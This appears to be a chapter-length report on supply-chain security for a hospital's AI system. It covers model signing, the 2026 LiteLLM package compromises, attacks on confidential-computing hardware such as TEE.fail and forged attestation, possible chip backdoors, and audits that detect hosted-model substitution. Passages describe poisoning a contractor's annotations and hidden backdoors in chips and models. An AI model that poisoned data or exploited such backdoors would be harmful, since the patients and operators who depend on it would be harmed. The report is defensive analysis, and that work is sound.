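Small developers can fairly object that these measures take too many resources, particularly keeping full training records. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that frequent fine-tuning requires repeated signing and that current methods cannot efficiently link training data to the models made from it. Signing alone takes far fewer resources, and model hubs could do most of the work. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub sign each model by default on upload, using the publisher's logged-in account. This would spare volunteers the effort, but an attacker who took over the account could also sign models.

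The hospital keeps records of its letters, and it can do the same for the model. For each version, it can sign a file containing the training settings and the hashes of the base model, the letters and the finished weights. If the hospital does its own compression, it can add the compression program's version, the compiler settings and the calibration data. This would take a few minutes per version. Another hospital that adopts the assistant could then repeat the compression and trace a faulty batch of letters.

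## The LiteLLM compromise and the software around the model

A model needs other software to load it, send it requests and pass on its answers. In the hospital, the gateway library does this and holds the access keys. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway library. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March 2026 and again in October, and used them to steal passwords and keys from people who installed them.

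### Why a gateway sits near so many keys

According to LiteLLM's project page, the library gives programs a single way to call more than 100 model providers. A program can use the library directly, or an organisation can run it as a shared server for all its model requests. Either way, LiteLLM needs keys for the providers, and it often runs on a machine that also stores database passwords and cloud logins. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), noted that an attacker who compromises such a package can steal these secrets without breaking into any of the providers.

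Developers usually install Python libraries with a program called pip, which downloads them from a public site called the Python Package Index (PyPI). If a library needs another library, called a **dependency**, pip installs that too, along with any libraries the dependency needs. Many machines therefore have LiteLLM only because their owners installed another program that needs it.

### How a security scanner became the way in

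LiteLLM's team used an automated build pipeline to test its code and publish new versions. One step ran Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known security flaws.

Aqua had disclosed a breach of its own on 1 March and replaced its credentials over the next few days. It did not revoke all the old ones at the same time, and it later said the attacker could have used one that still worked to copy the new ones. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also moved 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service to malicious code. Developers who had chosen an older version by its label could then get the malicious code instead.

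LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy and did not check its hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name two further weaknesses in *Security Townhall Updates*: all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing LiteLLM stored there were permanent. The malicious scanner could therefore read those credentials, which it did not need.

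TeamPCP had also attacked tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, thinks the group deliberately chose security tools because such tools tend to run in places that contain valuable credentials. A scanner also has a legitimate reason to read many files, so its owner is less likely to find this suspicious.

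On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) puts the upload of version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The source code on GitHub remained clean, so a developer who reviewed it before installing LiteLLM would have found nothing wrong.

In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's server component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, then encrypted them and sent them to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company.

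### Discovery and the disputed forty minutes

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, a research company, was the first to report the compromise. According to a personal blog post, *Anatomy of a supply chain attack* (2026), he was testing a plug-in for Cursor's code editor, and the plug-in installed LiteLLM as a dependency. His computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the new package. If the malware had used less memory, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

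Users also discussed the attack in a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page. The owner's account closed the report as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts filled it with irrelevant comments. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts. PyPI received 13 reports through its own malware-reporting button, which attackers can't switch off by taking over a project.

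Published accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. The 40-minute figure is almost certainly too low, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records, and it received its first malware report 79 minutes after the upload. Anyone who relied on that figure could have wrongly concluded that their installation was safe, although LiteLLM's advice to users covered a longer period, up to 16:00 UTC.

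PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 downloads a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations took the newest version automatically. The others specified an older version, which pip installed instead. The number of infected machines is unknown, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day.

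People who used LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were also unaffected. The company had specified exact versions of the image's dependencies, and the image did not use the malicious PyPI packages.

The company and PyPI deleted both versions by 16:00 UTC. Over the following days the company replaced its credentials, hired Mandiant to investigate, and compared earlier releases with the source code. It resumed publishing on 30 March with version 1.83.0, which came from a new pipeline.

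### From stolen keys to other suppliers

The stolen credentials remained useful to criminals after the packages were removed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. These included domains belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that anyone broke into that company, since a stolen file might only contain an employee's login for one service. The list of domains still gives a better idea of the attack's reach than the download count does.

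A compromised software package can lead to poisoned training data. Suppose the hospital's annotation contractor drafts its annotations with a language model that it calls through LiteLLM. A malicious update to LiteLLM could steal the contractor's cloud password, which would let the attacker copy the patients' letters. If the password also allowed editing, the attacker could change the doses in a few dozen letters before the contractor returned them. The hospital would then receive poisoned data even though it had never installed the package, the contractor had signed a contract, and the annotators were honest.

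The hospital's own hashes would reveal changes to the text of the letters, but not altered annotations or copied letters. The hospital would depend on the contractor to discover and report the theft.

### Two earlier attacks on AI packages

Attackers had already used packages to reach AI developers. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI as "torchtriton", the name of a dependency that PyTorch's maintainers distributed from their own site. For several days, people who used pip to install PyTorch's daily test version on Linux received the malicious package, because pip gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's site. Since the attacker did not need to steal any of PyTorch's credentials, stricter control over publishing would not have prevented the attack, but a lock file with the expected hash would have made the installation fail.

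In December 2024 attackers targeted Ultralytics, the developer of YOLO11. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of its package installed a cryptocurrency miner on victims' computers. According to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*, the company removed them and released a fixed version, 8.3.43, but users soon reported that 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 were malicious too. A miner slows the computer down, so victims have a reasonable chance of noticing it. The LiteLLM attackers instead stole credentials, which are more valuable and could help them compromise more packages.

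### Three defences against the March attack

A **fixed version**, also called a pinned version, makes the installer use one particular release instead of the newest. If LiteLLM's team had pinned Trivy before 19 March, the pipeline would not have installed 0.69.4. A version number or label may not be enough, because it can be redirected to different files, as happened with Trivy's labels. PyPI therefore recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. If the file behind a version number changes, its hash no longer matches and the installation stops. The common command `pip freeze` produces a similar list without hashes.

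**Separated build stages** limit what each tool can reach. Dholakia and Jaff planned to run tests, security scans and publishing in different environments. A malicious scanner could then read the source code, which is already public, but not the publishing credentials.

**Short-lived credentials** are less useful to an attacker who steals them. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, a build service proves its identity to PyPI and receives a credential that soon expires, so an attacker can't save it for later. The protection is weaker if the build stages are not separated, because a malicious scanner running beside the publishing step might be able to use the credential immediately.

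After the March attack, the company behind LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its container images. It also allowed only an account tied to one laptop in the office to approve a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

### The second attack, through the real pipeline

None of this prevented the attack in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

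On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the system, where they found a GitHub access token belonging to an owner of the company's account. The token gave control over every repository. The attacker used it to steal the tokens of two engineers, then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its code from a different repository. The approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

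At the start of the week of 19 October, the company relaxed the rule about the office laptop to publish corrections more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the company's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

| Defence | Attack in March | Attack in October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version of Trivy in the pipeline | Would have kept the malicious scanner out | Irrelevant, because the attacker did not use Trivy |
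| Separated build stages | Would have kept the credentials from the scanner | Could not stop someone who controlled the publishing stage |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have made stolen ones useless within a short time | The pipeline obtained valid ones for the attacker |
| Signed container images | Not yet in use | The pipeline signed the malicious image |
| Fixed versions on users' machines | Protected users | Protected users |

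The company initially wrote that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The controls were not that independent, because one owner could turn most of them off, and a release process is only as secure as the account that can change its rules. That owner's token was stored in an experimental tool. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the token would also have let the attacker remove the laptop rule if it had still been in force.

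The security company Socket found that the build record for the container image listed the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. A program that compared the record with the expected name would have rejected the image, even though its signature was valid. A person reading the record could easily have missed the difference.

The malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the container image was available for slightly longer. This time, people who used the official image were exposed if they followed a label such as "latest" or "main-stable". The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could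 be accessed with stolen Amazon logins.

Socket estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 23 million downloads a week, or roughly 237,000 in the time the package was available. By PyPI's method, about 21% of installations took the newest version in October, compared with nearly half in March. Users may have learned to pin their versions after the first attack. But the October figures come from two companies that may count differently, so the size of the change is uncertain.

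### What fixed versions cost

A user who pins software to one version also keeps that version's flaws. In March, LiteLLM's company advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later version once the company had checked one. It later disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how the LiteLLM server checks access keys that lets an attacker insert database commands into a request. LiteLLM lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. Users who stayed on 1.82.6 therefore avoided the malware but kept a serious flaw in the component that protects their keys.

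PyPI suggests a **dependency cooldown**, which makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have been more than long enough to avoid both LiteLLM attacks. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, exempt security fixes from the cooldown by default, so urgent fixes need not be delayed.

Cooldowns could become less effective if everyone adopted them, because somebody has to discover the malware during the wait. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware in March only because his machine installed the new version at once. This is less of a worry because PyPI has researchers who scan new packages and don't need to install them on working machines. But malware that stayed inactive for a week could outlast a three-day cooldown if the scanners missed it.

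For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM's company plans to release fixes through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. This would give the registry's users time to update, but people who rely on the public version would remain exposed without knowing it, and an attacker who obtained the private fix could use it to attack them before the public fix came out.

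The simplest protection is to have fewer dependencies. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, a French AI company. LiteLLM was unaffected because its developers had written their own code to call Mistral's service instead of using the package. The hospital calls only one model and one speech service, so it could do without a gateway that supports a hundred providers. Its programmers would then have to maintain and secure a small amount of code themselves.

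If the hospital keeps the gateway, it can use a lock file, apply a cooldown to routine updates and assign someone to read the security notices. It can also limit the gateway's machine to contacting only the addresses it needs. With that restriction, the malware in March would still have collected the keys, but it could not have sent them to the attackers' domain.

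## Accelerators, firmware and the limits of secure hardware

When the hospital fine-tunes its model on a rented server, patients' letters pass through chips, firmware and management tools that its IT department did not choose. Checking the model and the software around it won't protect the letters if somebody else can read or alter the server's memory.

### What lies beneath the model

A rented AI server contains accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and a central processor (CPU) that runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. It also has a **baseboard management controller**, a small separate computer for managing the server remotely. Nertney (2023) explains in the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that technicians can log in to this controller over its own network connection, see the server's screen, update its firmware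 and control its power.

| Part | Supplier | What a customer renting the server can check |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia, which relies on a factory to make its designs | Its identity and performance, but not its circuits |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | Its version and hash, but not most of its source code |
| CPU and its firmware | Intel or AMD | Its identity and firmware version |
| Management controller | Server or motherboard maker | Little or nothing |
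| Hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers | Cloud company | Little or nothing |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconstruct how Nvidia's H100 GPU protects data, using the messages that pass between the chip and its drivers. It identifies several small processors inside the GPU, each with its own role in the protection. In some servers, a chip made by another company, Microchip, also checks part of the GPU's firmware at start-up. Nvidia has published some of its driver code but keeps most of the relevant software closed. An Nvidia conference talk and Nvidia's patents name different processors as the one that sets up the protection, and the researchers could not settle the question from outside.

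A fault in a lower layer can defeat the security of everything above it. Smith and Ingram warn that hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits inside a chip, could corrupt a model, add a backdoor or leak information. They also cite an experiment in which researchers with physical access to a GPU copied an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

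In 2025 CISA, the US cyber security agency, listed the server-management flaw CVE-2024-54085 as one that attackers were using. The management controller can reach so much of the server that Nertney calls its connection potentially "catastrophic" in the wrong hands. Reinstalling the operating system may not remove an intruder, because the controller runs its own software. The hospital can't fix such a flaw on a rented server. It can only ask the cloud company when it installed the fix and whether it keeps the controllers on a separate network.

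### How confidential computing works

Encryption commonly protects data in storage and crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. On an ordinary server, the cloud company's administrators can then read the GPU's memory and change its settings. **Confidential computing** is a set of hardware features that aim to keep the data secret from them while the server is using it.

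The processor creates a protected area called a **trusted execution environment** (TEE). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, which is the share of a server that one customer rents. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor can't read. Nvidia's H100 GPU adds a protected region in its own memory. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a shared buffer, and the GPU copies it and decrypts it inside the protected region. Results come back the same way.

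The hospital needs evidence that these protections are on before it sends anything. Attestation provides that evidence, and for an H100 it works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into each GPU and destroys every other copy. It keeps the matching public key, and a certificate identifies the chip as one of Nvidia's.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware before running it. It also calculates hashes of the firmware and settings, which engineers call measurements.
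3. Software in the hospital's virtual machine sends the GPU a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The GPU returns a report containing the random number and 64 measurements. It signs the report with a key that a chain of certificates links to the key from the factory.
5. A checking program verifies the signature and the certificates, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes for that firmware.

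The CPU produces a similar signed report about the virtual machine. If both reports pass, the hospital can send the key that decrypts its letters or its model's weights. According to Nvidia, this exchange typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down later requests.

These protections would also help against an intruder in the management controller. Nertney explains that an H100 in confidential mode blocks the controller's routes to customers' data and lets it read only basic information about the card's health. The controller can still send a command to turn confidential mode off, but the change takes effect only after a reset, during which the GPU erases its memory. An intruder could therefore interrupt the hospital's work but might not be able to read its letters.

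### What an attestation report leaves open

Like a signature on a model file, a valid attestation report shows where something came from but not whether it is safe. If the approved firmware has an undiscovered flaw, its measurements will still match the reference values. The hospital no longer has to trust every administrator at the cloud company, but it has to trust Nvidia, which designs the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the main checking service. It also has to trust either Intel or AMD.

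A failed check doesn't prove tampering either. Nvidia can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in a GPU so that the rest keeps working, but this repair changes the chip's measurements. Nvidia warned that some older drivers don't recognise the new values and therefore report a mismatch. A customer who sees a mismatch should investigate before accusing the cloud company of tampering.

Outsiders can test some of Nvidia's claims. Gu and colleagues wrote a program to read every location in the H100's main block of control registers, which hold the chip's settings and status, from the host computer, as a dishonest administrator might. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, so the chip's firewall was hiding nearly all of the locations. However, 1,042 locations still returned other values. Managing the GPU requires some access, but Nvidia has not published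 a full description of the registers, and the team asked it to explain what these 1,042 locations do.

The researchers also examined six ways in which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. The GPU's control processor receives encrypted commands, but most of the information about their order and progress is readable. An attacker who controls the host could use this information to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so their timing could reveal their size. The team could not assess the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming system for GPUs, because the software is closed. They reported all their findings to Nvidia. None of the weaknesses described here would directly expose the hospital's letters, but a customer could not have learned about these weaknesses from an attestation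 report.

The protection also depends on the GPU model. *Confidential LLM Inference* (September 2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package or the direct links between GPUs, so data for a job spread over several H100s has to pass through the host. The newer B100 encrypts both, although no cloud company offered it in confidential mode at the time. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now lists support on three generations of the company's hardware.

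### Reading secrets from the memory bus

The CPU's memory chips sit on separate modules and exchange data with the processor over a set of wires called the memory bus. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that use an **interposer**, a device fitted between a memory module and its slot. Intel's SGX, which appears in the table, protects part of a program, whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine.

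| Attack | Server hardware affected | What the interposer does | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon with older DDR4 memory (SGX) | Records encrypted traffic | Secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Intel Xeon with DDR4 memory (SGX) | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory | The ability to read and change protected memory |
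| TEE.fail | Newer Intel Xeon (SGX and TDX) and AMD Zen 5 EPYC (SEV-SNP), with DDR5 memory | Records encrypted traffic | Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI because it affects recent servers and the technologies that Nvidia's protection depends on. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they built the equipment for the attack for less than 1,000 dollars, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at about 170,000 dollars. The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The server's owner has both, but a thief who got into a data centre for five minutes would probably not control the operating system.

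The weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. If *k* is the key, *a* the address in memory and *m* the data, the encrypted result is

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*).

Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value *c*. If an address holds either "yes" or "no", someone who has learned which encrypted value means "yes" can recognise it from then on without knowing the key *k*. By comparing repeated values, the researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a recording of a single signing operation.

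An older version of SGX for personal computers avoided the problem by also using a number *n* that changed with every write:

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *n*, *m*).

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers so that it could protect 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. The change had a good reason, since few AI workloads would fit in 512 megabytes. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a fix requires new hardware. Servers already in use will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

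Nvidia had avoided the same weakness on the connection to the GPU. Nertney calls it "unacceptable" for repeated messages to look identical there once encrypted, and describes using a number that changes with each message to prevent this. Data could therefore have stronger encryption on its way to the GPU than in the CPU's memory.

### What a stolen key can forge

The Intel key came from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. With that key, the researchers could sign a report stating that any computer, even one with no protection, was running a protected virtual machine. A customer who checked the signature and certificates would find nothing wrong.

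The researchers passed Nvidia's check without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report, while the work ran without protection. They demonstrated this with a program for running code notebooks and with a chat interface for a language model. The GPU's report proves only that a genuine, correctly configured GPU exists somewhere. The link between that GPU and the customer's virtual machine depends on the CPU's report being genuine.

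A key stolen from one machine could therefore harm people who never used that machine. If the hospital accepted any server with a valid Intel report, a dishonest seller of cheap computing time could forge a report with the stolen key and read every letter.

Ciphertext hiding, a feature AMD added to its newest processors after earlier attacks, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. It can't stop a device on the memory bus from reading that memory, and researchers used such a device to recover signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running in a protected virtual machine.

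### When the manufacturers' reply holds

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledged that the attack affected its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but repeated that Intel's protections do not cover such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no mitigations because physical attacks were also outside the scope of its protections. In response to the two earlier attacks, Intel advised customers to understand how well a platform's owner physically protects it. Intel also recommended an integrity feature on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

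Both companies had published these limits before the attacks, so accusing them of breaking a promise would be unfair. Nvidia's position is less consistent. Its 2023 white paper excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, but one of its goals for the H100 is that interposers on DDR memory "cannot leak data or code". The paper also leaves protecting the CPU's memory to Intel and AMD, which had promised less. A reader of Nvidia's paper alone would have expected more protection than the whole system could provide.

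The manufacturers' reply is reasonable for a data centre with guards, restricted entry and vetted technicians. An attacker there would have to install a device unnoticed and also control the server's software. Confidential computing is still useful in such a data centre, because most intruders will never touch the hardware.

| Attacker | Does confidential computing protect the data? |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | Yes, unless the processor or its firmware has a flaw |
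| Intruder who controls the host's software from a distance | Largely, but the intruder can shut the server down |
| Technician who can install an interposer and control the software | Not on the affected processors |
| Dishonest owner of the server | Not on the affected processors |
| Chip designer | No |

The reply fails when the customer distrusts the server's owner. Chuang and colleagues found this situation in blockchain networks, where anybody can join with a server in any location if it passes attestation. Several AI services could face it too. The hospital might rent GPUs from an unknown owner through an online marketplace because they cost less. Nvidia also promotes confidential computing to developers who want to install a secret model on a customer's own premises. If the speech company supplied its model to the hospital this way, the hospital would physically control the server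 and the speech company would be at risk.

Guards also can't stop attacks that need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to use software alone to extract a fundamental secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation than those in TEE.fail. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and then read the secret from its fuses, where the manufacturer had stored it. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. Manufacturers can correct some flaws of this kind with new firmware, but a customer can't change a chip's secret after someone has copied it.

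GPU memory has a separate weakness. In August 2026, OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, passed on guidance about GPUThor, an attack that reads memory in patterns that flip nearby bits. Error correction stopped two earlier attacks of this type, but GPUThor causes more errors than error correction can repair and can put a GPU out of action. Flipped bits in a model's weights might also change its answers, and a hash that matched when the model loaded doesn't guarantee that the weights are still intact.

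A customer can reduce the risk of a forged report by accepting reports only from particular machines. Intel says that platform owners can show which certificates belong to processors they control. The cloud company could give the hospital a list of these certificates, and the hospital would then reject a key stolen from a server elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that the organisation operating a machine vouch for it alongside the chip maker. These measures are sensible, but they offer little to anyone who wants to avoid trusting the operator at all, because they rely on the cloud company at least to guard its building and keep its list accurate.

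### The H20 dispute

Researchers can demonstrate the flaws that attacks like TEE.fail exploit, but an accusation that a manufacturer hid something on purpose is much harder to test. In July 2025 China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and Nvidia denied the allegation. A hardware backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a chip or take data from it, and it need not involve a model's weights.

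To prove that a chip has a backdoor, an accuser would have to find the mechanism, show other people how to activate it, and rule out an innocent explanation. The last step is difficult. The 1,042 readable locations in the H100, for example, might be ordinary management functions, forgotten test features or something worse. Even a working exploit could rely on a programming mistake, and a company that wanted a backdoor could disguise it as a mistake.

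A denial is no easier to prove. Nvidia could let inspectors read its firmware, but they would also have to verify that the chips on sale run exactly that firmware and that the circuits match the published design. Attestation can't reassure someone who suspects Nvidia, because Nvidia issues the certificates and the reference values. Opening a chip to examine its circuits is difficult and, as Gu and colleagues note, carries a high risk of destroying it. Even if that chip matched the design, the inspector would have to assume that the others did too. As with spot checks on training steps, a small random sample would probably miss a few altered chips in a large shipment.

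Testing a working chip may never reveal a backdoor that responds only to one secret 128-bit code. An inspector who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The cryptographic backdoors in models are similarly hard to find by testing. New firmware could also add a backdoor after the inspection.

The buyer can still make some backdoors harder to use. A backdoored chip that needs outside commands or sends data out has to communicate through the server. If the server's CPU, controller and network equipment come from companies other than the chip's supplier, the buyer can block and log unexpected connections. This would prevent the simplest forms of remote control, whoever designed them, but it wouldn't stop a mechanism that activates when certain data passes through the chip.

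### Checking where a chip is

US proposals for location verification would give chips, or the systems around them, a way to show where they are. A government could then check whether exported chips had stayed where the exporter said they would. Some customers want location verification to confirm that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, operators of confidential computing began adopting such checks.

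One possible method would be to time a reply. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most

*d* = 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away.

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the trusted computer that contacted it. The true distance is usually much shorter, since signals travel more slowly in cables than light does in a vacuum and the chip needs time to sign. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network could have caused it. Several trusted computers in different places could narrow the area down, but the method would not distinguish a guarded data centre from a warehouse next door.

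The method also assumes that only the chip has its key. If someone extracted the key, any computer near the trusted one could reply for the chip while the chip was on another continent. Location checks meant to defend against stolen attestation keys would therefore need a secret that the same attackers could not steal, or independent evidence from the data centre's operator.

A publicly documented location check is not a backdoor, and a chip can support one without letting anyone disable the chip or read its data. But foreign customers might reasonably worry about a feature that another government had required, particularly if new firmware could extend it. Publishing the code that handles location requests, and letting owners see and log each request, would address part of that concern, though owners would still have no practical way to confirm that the chip had no undisclosed functions.

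## Hosted models and agent tools that change after approval

The hospital can hash the drafting model on its own servers and keep using that same file, but it can't do this with the speech service, because the speech company runs the model on its own machines and sends back only text. The company could replace the model an hour after the hospital approved it without changing the web address or the format of the replies.

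### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and a company can save money by running a cheaper version than the one it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can check for this. The customer runs a copy of the model from the published weights, sends the same prompts to the copy and the service, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. A single answer proves little because language models choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer a prompt in many ways.

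To measure how similar two answers are, the test lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same character. Let *R* be the average count for two reference answers to the same prompt, *S* the average for two answers from the service, and *X* the average for one of each. The test calculates

*D* = *R* + *S* − 2*X*.

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. Suppose reference answers match each other in 12 places on average, the service's answers in 14, and mixed pairs in 10. Then *D* = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets a thousand times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than ten shuffles give 6 or more, chance would produce such a difference less than 1% of the time.

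In trials with known changes, the test used ten answers to each of 25 prompts and had a median detection rate of 77% for models that had been compressed or watermarked (given a hidden pattern that marks their text as machine-written). In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected swaps between unrelated models, but it detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time.

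In summer 2024 the team tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the services did not match the weights Meta had published. With a 1% false-positive threshold, fewer than one of the eleven would be expected by chance. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the team did not share the research with any of the tested companies before publication.

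### Innocent reasons for a difference

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but dishonesty is only one possible cause. A provider may compress a model to reduce running costs, which may barely affect its quality. It may also reuse stored answers, add a watermark or implement a setting incorrectly. When Gao and colleagues wrote, only two of the nine companies disclosed an optimisation that could change the answers.

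Answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model differed from those produced with Meta's weights about as much as answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may have swapped the model, or it may have run the genuine one at a lower randomness setting, which could also explain why its answers varied less than the reference answers.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the settings that providers apply to hosted models. Providers choose how random the answers are, penalise repeated words and add standing instructions, usually without documenting any of it. The team found that one model developer's own service applied a presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written, so even the developer's service could fail a strict comparison with the bare weights. An auditor therefore has to accept every reasonable configuration,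 which makes cheating harder to detect.

### Providers that cheat only some of the time

A dishonest provider can send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked whether the test by Gao and colleagues could detect this. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which was no better than its false-alarm rate. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style also did no better than chance at telling a model from its compressed version.

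A provider can also recognise an audit that uses prompts from a well-known test, and send those prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Asking the model for its name is even easier to defeat. Cai and colleagues found that other models usually claimed to be Llama when given a standing instruction to do so.

*API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, then subtracts the surprise expected from the model and divides by the standard deviation. A change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the program adjusts for the overall shift before counting the answers that score above 3. If the advertised model's scores followed a bell curve, only about one answer in 740 would score that high.

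When a substitute answered one in ten of 200 requests, this method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that the team considered honest. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of the substitutions when the team adjusted them to tolerate the same range of settings. An independent repeat would be useful because the company compared its own method with rival tests that it had adapted.

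### Resellers, and models with no published weights

Nobody outside OpenAI can run a reference copy of GPT-5, but a customer who buys access through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from OpenAI's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and examined three popular ones. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed an identity check based on the style of their answers. The models two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

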